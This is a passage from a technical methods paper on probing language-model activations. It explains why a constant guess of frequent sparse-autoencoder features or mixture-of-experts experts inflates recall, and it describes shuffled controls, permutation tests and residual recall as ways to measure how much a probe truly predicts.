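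Their other figures give a rough upper limit on the recall of a constant guess for Mixtral. On three datasets, the busiest expert receives on average 1.39, 1.40 and 1.99 times as many tokens as it would if use were even. Even use would give each of Mixtral's eight experts a firing rate of 0.25. If the counts include both of the experts that each token uses, the busiest expert's rate is about 0.35 on the first two datasets and 0.50 on the third. A constant guess of two experts has a recall equal to the average of their rates, which can't exceed the busiest expert's rate.

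A side effect of the OD-MoE design supports the same conclusion. Without regular correction, the compressed copy starts writing different text from the original, and its recall falls to around 0.30 by the 256th token. It still uses experts at roughly the usual rates, but for the wrong text, so its recall is little better than that of a random guess.

Recalls of 0.84 and above on Mixtral are therefore unlikely to come from firing rates alone. The limit is indirect, because firing rates depend on the data and the datasets differ.

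*Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) decodes the active experts in four other models, using either the part of the activations that controls the router or an equally large part that captures the most variance. The router part gave recalls of 0.989 to 0.999, as expected, because the router chooses experts from that information. The high-variance part gave 0.405 to 0.798. A decoder with a constant term can learn firing rates from either input, so the lower scores are a rough upper limit on how much firing rates could contribute to recall. In the model that scored 0.798, firing rates could account for a large share of the recall.

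Accuracy is a poor substitute for recall here, as it is for features. *MoE-Beyond* (Gavhane, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) reports 97.5 percent accuracy for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but the model activates only 6 of 64 experts, so predicting that every expert is inactive would already give 90.6 percent. The paper's F1 score of 0.86 is better evidence. In one layer, each expert was active between 800 and 1,400 times over 122 prompts, so always guessing the same six experts would give a recall of at most about 0.15 there.

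Within a single prompt, by contrast, a handful of experts accounted for most of the selections. *Mira* (2026) similarly finds that a few experts dominate most layers, and that which experts these are depends on the kind of text. A predictor could therefore beat a constant guess for the whole dataset by recognising the prompt's subject and predicting the experts usually selected for that subject. This is real predictive fit, but it requires no information about the individual token.

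Stronger baselines can test for this. *SeqMoE* compares against several simple methods, one of which keeps the experts used most while the model read the prompt and doesn't change them while the model writes. With room for 15 percent of all experts, the best of the simple methods has an average hit rate of 60 percent, so this one reaches at most that. In a model with 128 experts per layer, 15 percent is about 19 experts. Wang and colleagues' predictor names only 11 and has a recall of about 0.9, so it must use more than a list of the experts used most in the prompt.

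Repeating the previous token's experts is another guess that takes little compute and changes with the text. In *Who Should Own the Expert Cache?* (2026), this guess has a recall of 32 to 36 percent, compared with 64.7 percent for a trained predictor. Measured against this guess instead of the constant one, the trained predictor's skill is between 0.45 and 0.48. The trained predictor's recall also varies substantially from layer to layer.

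Differences between datasets are also hard to interpret without a baseline. *A Spatio-Temporal Expert Prefetching Framework for Efficient MoE-based LLM Inference* (2026) reports accuracies mostly above 80 percent, with the highest on mathematics problems, and attributes this to more consistent use of experts in mathematical text. More consistent use would probably also make it easier to guess experts from their frequency alone, so the higher accuracy may not mean that the predictor reads more from each token. *In-depth Analysis on Caching and Pre-fetching in Mixture of Experts Offloading* (2025) reports a recall of 84.6 percent on a single short prompt, for which the baseline is unknown.

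High recall for experts is not a reason to expect high recall for features. Developers often add a training penalty that spreads tokens evenly across experts, so the experts fire at similar rates and the constant guess scores poorly. The standard sparse autoencoder objective has no such penalty, and some features are active on nearly every token. A recall of 0.84 corresponds to a skill of 0.75 if the constant guess scores 0.35, as it might on Mixtral, but only 0.59 in the running example at $k = 50$.

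## Shuffled controls

A constant predictor gives the best score available from a fixed list of features. Few trained probes produce a fixed list, so a researcher may also want to know what the same probe would score if the activations contained no information about the labels. A shuffled control estimates this by breaking the pairing between inputs and labels and computing the score again. The researcher then compares the new score with the original. How much marginal fit the control captures depends on what the researcher shuffles, and one common choice captures almost none.

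### Scoring the trained probe against other inputs

The cheapest control leaves the probe as it is. For each test input, the researcher takes the probe's list of $k$ features and counts how many of them are active on a different, randomly chosen input. Over every possible pairing of lists and supports, the average number of hits is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i\sum_{i'}|T_k(i)\cap S_{i'}| = \sum_j q_jp_j$$

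which is the probe's marginal fit. (The sum includes each list's own support, but this makes little difference when $N$ is large.) The right-hand side needs only the naming rate and firing rate of each feature, so a researcher can calculate marginal fit without shuffling anything. Actual shuffles are still useful because they show how much the total varies by chance.

The same method splits recall when inputs have different numbers of active features, a case the identity for hits does not cover. A hit on an input with support $S$ counts as $1/|S|$, and the average recall against other inputs is $\sum_j q_j\,E[A_j/|S|]$. The probe's actual recall exceeds this average by $\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(B_j, A_j/|S|)$, which is its predictive fit measured in recall.

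In the running example, the trained probe gets 32 hits per input, and its lists get 30.41 when scored against other inputs. With 1,000 independent test inputs, the shuffled average has a standard deviation of about 0.02. The probe's lead of 1.59 hits is about 80 times that, so chance is not a plausible explanation. On a test set this large, even a lead of 0.04 hits would be two standard deviations above the control.

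This control works only on held-out inputs. On its own training data, the memorising probe from earlier would appear to have perfect predictive fit.

### Retraining on shuffled labels

Retraining on shuffled labels tests the whole procedure instead of one finished probe. The researcher permutes the label sets across the training inputs, trains a new probe on the mismatched pairs, and scores it on correctly paired test inputs. Because each label set stays intact, shuffling preserves the firing rates, the number of active features per input, and how often features occur together. It removes only the connection between the labels and the activations.

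Each control should repeat the rest of the procedure, including every choice the researcher makes on validation data. If the real result is the best of 30 layers, each control result should also be the best of 30 layers. Otherwise the real probe has 30 chances to score well by luck and the control has only one. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) makes a related criticism of an earlier method for detecting whether a language model saw a benchmark during training. That method chose its layer on a validation set and reported the result without correcting for the search.

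A researcher can also permute each feature's labels separately. This keeps each feature's firing rate but destroys co-occurrence between features, and it changes how many features are active on each input. In the earlier dataset, 60 percent of texts have 200 active features and the rest have 50. After separate shuffles, every text would have roughly 140. In the running example, where every input has exactly 50 active features, the number would vary with a standard deviation of about 4.4.

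For a linear probe that fits a separate yes-or-no classifier for each feature, the two shuffles give nearly the same control score. Each feature's weights depend only on that feature's labels, and either shuffle puts those labels in a random order. The scores can differ when features share parameters, as in the map through 25 intermediate dimensions that Herasimchyk and colleagues used. When label sets stay whole, such a map can use one intermediate dimension to fit a group of features that occur together. Separate shuffles break up these groups, so the control's fitting problem differs from the real probe's. Permuting whole label sets is therefore the better default, and separate shuffles are mainly useful for testing whether co-occurrence affects the score.

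### Random labels that ignore firing rates

The weakest control replaces the labels with random ones. Suppose a researcher gives each training input in the running example 50 features drawn at random from all 1,000. Every feature now has a firing rate of about 0.05, so training on these labels doesn't lead the probe to rank the universal features first. It predicts each feature on about 5 percent of inputs and gets $0.05 \times 50 = 2.5$ hits on the true test labels. The probe trained on the real labels gets 32 hits, a lead of 29.5, but only 1.59 of its hits are predictive fit. A constant predictor would also pass this control, with a lead of 27.9.

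| Control | Firing rates | Co-occurrence | New training | Hits in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe scored against other inputs | kept | kept | no | 30.41 |
| Whole label sets permuted | kept | kept | yes | 30.41 |
| Each feature permuted separately | kept | lost | yes | 30.41 |
| Random labels, 50 per input | lost | lost | yes | 2.5 |

In their study of noun properties, Herasimchyk and colleagues used a second baseline besides the random numbers. They gave each noun its real number of properties but chose the properties at random. The table below gives F1 scores for the ten highest-ranked properties, on the 541 nouns described earlier (the McRae norms) and on 4,436 words from the Buchanan norms.

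| Labels | McRae | Buchanan |
|---|---|---|
| Real properties | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Random properties, same number per word | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Random numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The apparent lead on the McRae nouns is 0.24 or 0.15, depending on the baseline. The claim that these methods can partly predict random properties rests on the held-out score of 0.10. But the word vectors can't contain information about properties that a researcher assigned at random. Unless data leaked between the training and test sets, the 0.10 must come from some properties being more common than others.

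It is unclear how that happened. The paper describes the second baseline as a random choice from all possible properties. If all 2,526 properties had been equally likely, ten guesses would have an expected F1 of about 0.005, far below 0.10. The baseline may therefore have kept some of the original frequencies, in which case much of the 0.10 is marginal fit. Consistent with this, the map's score rose only to 0.13 when its input was the shuffled properties themselves, which were the correct answers. Permuting the existing label sets would have avoided the uncertainty, because a permutation always keeps the firing rates.

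Herasimchyk and colleagues also ran a control in which they shuffled only part of the labels, replacing each noun's categories, such as "bird" and "animal" for a raven, with random ones and leaving its other properties alone. The F1 score fell from 0.25 to 0.23, which they take as evidence that corrupting essential knowledge hardly matters. But a raven has only three categories in the dataset, and the average noun has 13.4 properties, so the score over all properties probably could not have fallen far. Scoring the categories separately would have been a stronger test.

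### When a retrained control scores below the constant predictor

The two controls that retrain on permuted labels match the constant predictor's 30.41 hits because the example's features are either always active or equally rare. With more varied firing rates, these controls usually score lower because fitting shuffled labels adds noise to the ranking.

For a least-squares probe, the size of this noise is easy to estimate. Let $d$ be the number of dimensions in the activation vector, $n$ the number of training inputs and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations. After the shuffle, the labels of a feature with firing rate $p$ are noise around $p$ with variance $p(1-p)$. The fitted weights therefore have an average of zero and a covariance of about $p(1-p)\,\Sigma^{-1}/n$. For a new activation vector $x$, measured from the mean, the variance of the score is

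$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,x^T\Sigma^{-1}x$$

The average of $x^T\Sigma^{-1}x$ over inputs is $d$, so the typical variance is $p(1-p)d/n$. This approximation holds when $n$ is well above $d$, and the noise is larger when $n$ is close to $d$.

We can see the effect on recall by changing the running example so that 20 of the 970 non-universal features have a firing rate of 0.3 and the other 950 have a rate of 0.0147. Each input still has 50 active features on average. The constant predictor predicts the 30 universal features and the 20 common ones, so it averages $30 + 20 \times 0.3 = 36$ hits per input.

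Suppose a researcher trains a least-squares probe on shuffled labels, with 4,000 dimensions and 40,000 inputs. The scores of the common features centre on 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.145, and those of the rare features centre on 0.0147 with a standard deviation of 0.038. There are so many rare features that a few outrank common ones on any given input. If the noise is roughly normal, the control selects about 17.8 common features and 2.2 rare ones, and gets 35.4 hits. With half the training data, it would get fewer than 35.

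A real probe could score between the shuffled control and the constant predictor, at 35.7 hits for example. If it beats the control by more than sampling noise, the activations contain some information about the labels. But the constant predictor's fixed list would still find more active features, because the probe loses more from noisy weights than it gains from that information. The probe would look useful if a researcher reported only the shuffled control, while someone who saw only the constant predictor's score for comparison might conclude that the activations contain nothing. Reporting both shows that more training data or a stronger penalty on the weights might help.

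A penalty on the probe's weights also affects the control. If the researcher chooses the penalty's strength separately for each shuffle, a very strong penalty will perform best on the validation data, because the shuffled labels have no real relationship to the inputs. The control then becomes almost identical to the constant predictor. If the researcher instead reuses the penalty chosen for the real labels, the control will be noisier and score lower.

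Rare features cause more trouble for logistic probes. The noise variance in log-odds is about $d/\bigl(np(1-p)\bigr)$, which grows as $p$ approaches zero. This formula understates the problem when a feature has fewer positive examples than the activations have dimensions. The rare features above are each active on about 590 of the 40,000 training inputs, and a logistic probe with 4,000 weights and no penalty may separate those inputs from the rest perfectly by chance.

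### The permutation test

A single shuffle gives one control score, which may be high or low by luck. Repeating the shuffle many times turns the comparison into a significance test. If the labels have no connection to the inputs, the real pairing is just one more random pairing, and its score is equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled ones. With $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{count}}{1 + B}$$

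where the count is the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real pairing.

The 1 in the numerator represents the real pairing. Without it, a probe that beat every shuffle would have a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. With $B$ shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is $1/(1+B)$, so a researcher needs at least 19 shuffles to reach 0.05 and 999 to reach 0.001. Ten shuffles are enough for a rough estimate of the control score, but they can't give a p-value below 0.09.

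*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses this formula, citing Phipson and Smyth (2010), for a different kind of control. It removes a probe's direction from a model's activations and measures how much the model's accuracy drops, then does the same with 500 random directions. The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.002, or about 0.016 after correcting for eight such tests. All the corrected values it reports are at or below 0.02. More random directions could have lowered these values, so the values give only a loose upper bound on the probability of getting such results by chance.

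Testing which individual features a probe predicts requires many more shuffles, because the threshold has to be corrected for multiple tests. Dividing a threshold of 0.05 among 1,000 features leaves 0.00005 for each, and a p-value that low requires at least 19,999 shuffles. That is practical when a researcher only rescores a trained probe, but it usually takes too much compute when every shuffle requires retraining the probe.

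Least-squares probes are an exception. Their predictions on the test inputs are a fixed matrix times the training labels. The matrix depends only on the activations and the penalty, so a researcher can compute it once and multiply it by each shuffled set of labels. Braun uses a method of this type, in which each refit takes one matrix-vector product.

Refitting the probe can change a test's result. Braun trains a probe to distinguish a benchmark's items from comparable items that the language model should not have seen. In simulations with no real difference, a permutation test that refitted the probe reported a difference 2 percent of the time. A bootstrap, which resampled the items with replacement but kept the fitted probe fixed, did so up to 9 percent of the time because it left out the variation due to training. The 9 percent figure does not carry over directly to a control that scores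 a trained probe against other inputs, because that control is not a bootstrap. If the test inputs are independent of the training data, the control is a valid test of that particular probe, but it does not measure how much the result would change if the researcher retrained the probe on new data.

A baseline subtracted from a score is also an estimate. Braun's probes could partly distinguish the two sets of items by superficial differences in the text, so he subtracted a baseline for this before running the permutation test. One result then had a p-value of 0.0075. Across different random splits of the data, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permuted scores. Including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745, and he reported no contamination. The corresponding check for a feature probe is to repeat the whole comparison with several train-test splits,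 since the firing rates and the constant predictor's list also change with the split.

A probe can get a low p-value even when its predictive fit is small. In the running example, 999 shuffles would give the trained probe a p-value of 0.001, the same as a perfect probe would get. The difference between the real and shuffled scores is therefore at least as important to report as the p-value.

### Shuffling documents instead of tokens

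The permutation test assumes that every pairing is equally likely when the labels are unrelated to the inputs. Tokens from the same document violate this assumption because they share a topic, a language and a style. If a researcher shuffles tokens individually, the shuffled scores vary too little, so chance results look significant.

Suppose a test set has ten documents of 100 tokens each. A feature is active on every token of five documents, and a probe names it on every token of four of those documents and one other. The correlation between the two across tokens is 0.6. When the researcher shuffles the 1,000 tokens individually, the correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so 0.6 is about 19 standard deviations above zero. But there are only ten independent cases, one per document. Of the 252 ways to choose five documents from ten, 26 match the feature's documents in at least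 four places, so a match this good happens by chance about 10 percent of the time.

The researcher should therefore move the labels of each document as a block. If the documents differ in length, the researcher can restrict exchanges to documents of similar length or first cut all documents to the same length. The number of documents then limits how small the p-value can be. In this example, there are only 252 distinct arrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below about 0.004, however many shuffles are run. The split into training and test data should also keep all of a document's tokens on the same side, or the probe may recognise a test document from its tokens in the training data.

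Jiang does both of these in a separate control. He trains small models on symbol sequences and uses linear probes to predict a running answer at every position. There are three tasks: whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, how many brackets are currently open (from 0 to 10), and which of six orders a set of three objects is in after a series of moves. For the control, he gives each sequence the full series of answers from another sequence, using ten permutations across three training runs of the models.

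| Task | Uniform guess | Position only | Shuffled controls | Real probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.498–0.502 | 0.9997 or higher |
| Open brackets | 0.091 | 0.242 | 0.242–0.243 | 1.000 |
| Order of three objects | 0.167 | 0.177 | 0.175–0.179 | 0.938 or higher |

The shuffled controls match the "position only" column, which gives the accuracy achievable from a token's position alone. In the bracket task this is more than twice the accuracy of a uniform guess. Every sequence starts with no open brackets and must close them all by the end, so some depths are much more likely at some positions. Shuffling whole sequences keeps each answer at its original position, so a probe that can read position from the activations can still learn these patterns. Shuffling single tokens would have removed the patterns and lowered the baseline, and the real probes' lead would then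 have included accuracy gained from reading position. The real probes lead by at least 0.49 on every task, so the choice of shuffle doesn't affect Jiang's conclusion, but it could decide the result for a weaker probe.

Position is a property of the input, so predicting from it counts as predictive fit under the definition used here. This part of predictive fit is uninteresting, and moving whole sequences removes it along with the marginal fit. Shuffling within topics does the same for predictive fit based on subject matter.

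### Control tasks and memorisation

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, the best-known shuffled control for probes, in 2019 to find out whether a probe's accuracy reflected the model's representations or the probe's own capacity to learn, not to test for marginal fit. According to *Pareto Probing*, they shuffled the labels across word types, so that every occurrence of a word had the same arbitrary label. They then trained a probe on these labels and scored it on test data. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

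A probe can do well on a control task by memorising each word's label, since many test words also appear in training. Its accuracy on the control task therefore includes both marginal fit and memorisation. Memorising words doesn't help when a researcher permutes labels across individual tokens, because the word then gives no information about the label. If the control labels are as unevenly distributed as the real ones, a constant guess correctly gets a selectivity of about zero. But a probe with real predictive fit can also have low selectivity if it is good at memorising words.

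*Pareto Probing* shuffles labels across tokens instead. It uses the memorisation score described earlier as a measure of a probe's complexity and plots it against accuracy on the real task. For each combination of language, task and type of word vector, the study trained 50 networks with up to five hidden layers. It trained each network on the real labels, on shuffled labels, and, for vectors that depend on context, on data with both the labels and the word order shuffled. Shuffling the words removes the sentence structure that might otherwise make arbitrary labels easier to memorise.

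On simple tasks such as labelling parts of speech, the networks that memorised least were about as accurate as those that memorised most, so high accuracy did not require memorisation. But the complexity score also includes some marginal fit, because even a network that could memorise nothing would get some of the shuffled training labels right by always choosing the most common one.

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) apply a control task to sparse autoencoder features. They use the features active near the end of Llama 3 8B to predict which of 17 part-of-speech tags each word in an English corpus has. For the control, they give every word type a random tag. The control probe has an accuracy of 0.54 and a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged equally over all tags) of 0.42.

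The paper gives two different macro F1 scores for the real probe, 0.97 in the text and 0.78 in a table of results. Both places give an accuracy of 0.88. The table is probably right, because the text also gives the gap to the control as 34 to 37 points. With the table's figures, the gap is 34 points for accuracy and 36 for macro F1, while a macro F1 of 0.97 would make the latter 55 points.

Nouns are the most common tag in the training data but make up only 16.5 percent of the tokens, so always guessing the most common tag is unlikely to explain the control's accuracy of 0.54. Most of that accuracy probably comes from memorised words. Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the gap between the control's accuracy and the real probe's that the identity of the word plays a minor role in the real probe's accuracy. The control does not establish this, because it measures how well the probe can memorise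 arbitrary tags, and real tags are easier to learn since they follow the word much more regularly.

Two other results suggest that the word itself matters a great deal. A probe on the model's input embeddings, which contain no information about the surrounding words, has the same accuracy of 0.88 and the same macro F1 of 0.78. In *Pareto Probing*, looking up each word in a dictionary built from the training labels is 86 percent accurate on a different English corpus. These baselines are more informative than random tags for a question about context.

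A researcher could build a similar control for the multi-label task by giving each token type the support of a randomly chosen input. A probe trained on these labels could learn to look up the support for each token it recognised. Comparing its performance with that of a probe trained on ordinary shuffled labels would show how much of this lookup it can learn. This matters because some features respond mainly to particular words.

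Some systems are meant to memorise. In *Predictive Associative Memory*, Dury (2026) trains a network to recall which states occurred close together in time, using simulated sequences of experience. The hardest cases are pairs with dissimilar vectors, none of which can be found by searching for the most similar vectors. On these pairs, the network's recall at 20 is 0.421. When Dury shuffles the order of the states within each sequence, recall falls by 90 percent, to about 0.04.

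This shuffle keeps every state, how often it occurs and which sequence it belongs to. The remaining 0.04 is therefore a reasonable estimate of recall without order information, and most of the 0.421 must depend on the order. But Dury scores the network on associations from its training data, and the network does not recall associations from starting states absent from that data. The shuffle rules out state frequency as the main explanation for the recall, but unlike a shuffled control on held-out inputs, it cannot distinguish a network that has memorised its training pairs from one that can predict new ones.

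## Features active on most inputs, and overlap with them as a test

A shuffled control estimates how much of a probe's score comes from firing rates, but it doesn't identify the features responsible. In the running example, those features are easy to find because the 30 universal features account for 30 of the constant predictor's 30.41 hits. In a real dictionary, the number of universal features depends on how the researcher trained the dictionary, which texts the dataset contains and what counts as one input. A list of these features can help test the probe, although the most obvious version of the test doesn't work.

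### Features that are frequent on single tokens

Sparse autoencoders can use their features very unevenly. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a TopK autoencoder with 2,048 features on a one-layer language model and had it select 256 of them for each token. If it used the features evenly, it would select each one for 12.5 percent of tokens. Over a million tokens, it instead used a minority of features heavily and selected 75.4 percent of the features for less than 1.25 percent of tokens each. It still selected 99.3 percent of the features at least once, so a count of features that ever fire would have missed this unevenness.

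These figures set a minimum recall for the constant predictor. The rarely used group contains 1,544 features with rates below 0.0125, so they fill at most 19.3 of the 256 places on average. The other 504 features fill the remaining 236.7 or more, so their average rate is at least 0.47. Predicting the same 256 most frequent features for every input therefore gives a recall of at least 0.47, compared with 0.125 for a random guess.

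The training objective affects how uneven the rates are. When Baker and Li added a penalty on the squared size of the activations, almost no features fell below a tenth of the even rate, and only 18.4 percent fell below half of it. With the penalty, the autoencoder explained 84.6 percent of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 90.0 percent without it. So two dictionaries for the same layer can have very different constant baselines.

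Some features are frequent because a feature's activation can't be negative. A dictionary can represent a quantity that varies in both directions with two features, one for positive values and one for negative, so that one of them is active on almost every token. According to Delisle and Tan, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* identified pairs of frequent features that point in opposite directions along the axis of greatest variance. If exactly one feature of a pair fires on each token, their firing rates add up to 1, and neither has to be active on every token. Over a whole paragraph, however, both are likely to fire at least once.

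### Pooling over tokens

Pooling makes a rare feature universal more easily when texts are longer. The earlier feature that fires independently on 2 percent of tokens would appear in 87 percent of 100-token paragraphs and 98.2 percent of 200-token documents. In 200-token documents, a rate of 1.15 percent per token is enough to pass the 90 percent threshold.

A feature's rate over documents depends on how its activity is spread as well as on its rate over tokens. Suppose another feature also fires on 2 percent of tokens, but only in a tenth of the documents, where it fires on one token in five. Its rate over documents is 10 percent. Pooling therefore tends to make features for common words and punctuation universal, while features for particular subjects stay below the threshold.

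Averaging each feature's activation over the document doesn't avoid this, because an average of non-negative numbers is positive whenever any of them is. But if a feature counts as active only when it fires on at least 5 percent of a document's tokens, the evenly spread feature's rate falls from 98.2 percent to below 1 percent, while the feature concentrated in a tenth of the documents stays at 10 percent.

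### Massive activations

Under ordinary pooling, a feature is universal if it is active on at least one token in every document, and some documents have a token in common. The massive activations described earlier, which Delisle and Tan study, occur at a few token positions, often including the first. At these positions, the activation vector lies almost entirely along one direction.

An autoencoder could reconstruct this vector with a single feature pointing in that direction, or with two features that point slightly to either side, because their sideways parts cancel when added. The TopK objective doesn't favour the simpler solution, since it has no penalty for using more features within the limit. In three of the models that Delisle and Tan tested (GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B), the autoencoder used about 63 of its 64 active features for this direction at the affected tokens.

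In Llama 3.1 8B, 62 features represent the direction, and they fire almost only at the first position. They are therefore active on a small share of tokens. But Llama begins every text with the same marker, and a token receives no information from later ones, so the activation vector at the first position is the same for every text, and so are the features that fire there. If a researcher pools over whole texts and includes the marker, all 62 features are active in every text, and a constant predictor gets 62 hits per text without any information about the text. Delisle and Tan don't discuss pooled supports, but this follows from where the features fire.

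The universal features also differ from one dictionary to the next. When Delisle and Tan trained a second autoencoder on the same Llama activations, starting from a different random initialization, only 3 percent of the first autoencoder's universal features had a close match in the second. A researcher therefore has to compute firing rates separately for each dictionary.

Leaving out the first position removes these features in Llama, but it isn't enough in Qwen-2.5-7B, where a single direction still accounts for 99.7 percent of the variance. Filtering activations by norm is more general. Delisle and Tan removed Qwen activations whose norm exceeded 5, 10 or 20 times the median. Each cutoff removed about 0.8 percent of activations at the layers they tested, or about one token in 125, so a paragraph could easily contain such a token.

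Another option is to change the autoencoder. For GPT-2, Delisle and Tan started training with one feature already pointing along the dominant direction. The median number of features that shared the direction fell from 65 to one, but the unexplained part of the remaining variance rose from 14.9 to 16.5 percent. Doubling the dictionary size left the median almost unchanged, at 64.

### Uniform datasets

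A feature can also be frequent because the texts are alike. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which features contribute to a linear probe's score on each prompt. Their features come from a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and reconstructs the output of part of a layer. One of their probes detects whether a film review is positive or negative. The feature most informative about this probe's score was present in 87 of 100 prompts and had nearly the same activation on positive and negative reviews. They conclude that it detects the type of text rather than the sentiment.

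The same feature was present in only about half of the prompts for a different probe, which detects toxic language. That dataset pairs toxic sentences with cleaned-up versions, and the feature's presence shifted the predicted probe score by more than 17 points. The feature was therefore informative in the toxicity dataset but close to constant in the sentiment dataset. Palit and colleagues describe it as a detector of expletives and slurs in the toxicity data and of film-review style in the sentiment data, so at least one of these descriptions is probably incomplete.

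Sentence templates have a similar effect. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studies briefly ambiguous sentences, such as "After the politician signed the bill", with 24 sentences for each grammatical pattern. One feature that affected the model's predictions fires on the word "the", which appears in every example sentence, so a probe could name that feature every time without distinguishing one sentence from another.

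### The share of predicted features that are universal

A researcher with a list of universal features can check what share of the probe's output they make up. Let $U$ be the set of universal features and $T_k(i)$ the $k$ features that the probe predicts on input $i$. The predicted share is the average of $|T_k(i)\cap U|/k$, and the true share is the average of $|S_i\cap U|/|S_i|$. A probe that predicts mostly universal features seems suspect.

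In the running example at $k = 50$, 30 of the constant predictor's 50 predictions are universal features, a share of 60 percent. A perfect probe has the same share, because all 30 features are active on every input, and so does the trained probe with 32 hits. Since the share doesn't distinguish a perfect probe from a predictor that ignores the input, it isn't evidence of marginal fit.

A mismatch between the two shares is only slightly more informative. The probe that found all 20 of the other active features but no universal ones has a predicted share of zero, which correctly shows that it misses the universal features but not how well it predicts the others. A predicted share above the true one may only mean that the cutoff is too small. For example, at $k = 30$, every feature that the constant predictor predicts is universal.

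### Overlap with the most frequent features

Comparing the probe's predictions with the constant predictor's whole list is more useful. In the running example, this list contains the 30 universal features and 20 of the rarer ones. The constant predictor's overlap with its own list is 1.00. A perfect probe predicts the 30 universal features plus 20 others that change with the input. The list includes an average of 0.41 features from those 20, so the perfect probe's overlap is $30.41/50$, or 0.608.

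A second measure compares the probe's predictions across inputs. If the probe predicts feature $j$ on a share $q_j$ of inputs, its predictions for two randomly chosen inputs have an average of $\sum_j q_j^2$ features in common. For the true supports, the average is $\sum_j p_j^2$. Dividing each by 50 gives a similarity of 1.00 for the constant predictor and 0.608 for the true supports. The researcher can compute both sums from the prediction rates $q_j$ and firing rates $p_j$ without comparing every pair of inputs.

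The next table compares several predictors on these measures and on residual recall, which counts only the features outside the universal set. Both trained probes get 32 hits, but the first fills its uncertain places with features from the constant predictor's list, while the second fills them with rare features picked at random.

| Predictor | Universal share | Overlap with frequent list | Similarity across inputs | Residual recall |
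|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant predictor | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.021 |
| 30 universal features and 20 random others | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.021 |
| Trained probe, fixed guesses | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Trained probe, random guesses | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Perfect probe | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

An overlap of 1.00 identifies a constant predictor. Lower values are ambiguous, because the predictor in the second row matches the perfect probe on both overlap and similarity without using the input. Its predictions vary as much as the true supports do, but independently of them.

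A high overlap isn't always a fault, either. When a probe has little information about the input, its best guess is usually the most frequent features. The two trained probes have the same number of hits and the same predictive fit, although their overlaps are 0.97 and 0.61. Overlap and similarity therefore describe how a probe fills its places, but a researcher still has to check whether the features that vary are correct.

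Similarity can reveal one problem that overlap misses. A badly trained probe might predict the same 50 rare features on every input. Its overlap with the frequent list could be close to zero, but its similarity would be 1.00. A check of this type would immediately find the problem in the three gene-expression models described earlier, whose predictions for most genes did not vary across perturbations.

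### Residual recall

Residual recall measures whether the features that vary are correct. The researcher first removes the universal features from every support and from the probe's ranking, then takes the $k'$ highest-scored features that remain, $T'_{k'}(i)$:

$$R_{\text{res}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{|T'_{k'}(i)\cap (S_i\setminus U)|}{|S_i\setminus U|}$$

The fraction is undefined for an input on which no other features are active, so the researcher leaves that input out. A natural choice for $k'$ is the average number of active features that remain, which is 20 in the running example.

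Taking the top $k'$ after removing the universal features gives every probe the same number of predictions. If the researcher instead deleted those features from each probe's original list of 50, a probe whose list included all 30 would have 20 predictions left, and a probe whose list included none would still have 50.

With 20 places, the constant predictor gets 0.41 hits, a residual recall of 0.021. The trained probe gets 2 hits, a residual recall of 0.10, and a perfect probe would score 1.00. Their ordinary recalls were 0.61, 0.64 and 1.00. The trained probe is only slightly ahead of the constant predictor on ordinary recall, but its residual recall is almost five times as high, even though it misses 18 of the 20.

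Removing the universal features doesn't change the trained probe's skill score of 0.081, because they contributed the same 30 hits to the probe and the constant predictor. Using residual recall changes the result more for the probe that predicts no universal features. Its skill at $k = 50$ was −0.53, but its residual recall is 1 if it ranks the 20 active features above its incorrect predictions.

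Researchers who evaluate recommender systems have a similar problem, since a list of the most popular films will suit many users. Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin (2010), in *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-N Recommendation Tasks*, tested recommenders both on all items and with the most popular ones removed. Users correspond to a probe's inputs, items to features, and the list of popular films to the constant predictor. The reason for removing popular items is partly different, because a recommendation is not much use if the user would have found the film anyway. An engineer who needs to load the right features needs the universal ones too, so it makes sense to report residual recall alongside ordinary recall.

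### Choosing the threshold

Residual recall depends on which features count as universal. The choice is clear in the running example because its features are either always active or very rare. The modified version from the previous section is more realistic, with 30 features that are always active, 20 with a rate of 0.3 and 950 with a rate of 0.0147.

Suppose a probe finds 7 of the 14 rare features active on an average input and fills its other places with the most frequent features available. The table below gives its recall, pooled over inputs, as the researcher removes more features. The cutoff always equals the average number of active features left.

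| Features removed | Active features left | Constant predictor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Rate above 0.9 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Rate above 0.2 | 14 | 0.015 | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the constant predictor has a residual recall of 0.30 because the 20 moderately common features remain. A researcher who assumed that removing the universal features left no marginal fit could mistake this 0.30 for evidence of prediction. Researchers should therefore report the constant predictor's score alongside the probe's at every threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 reduces the constant predictor's recall to 0.015 but the probe's only to 0.50. If the probe had learned only the firing rates, its recall would have fallen with the constant predictor's.

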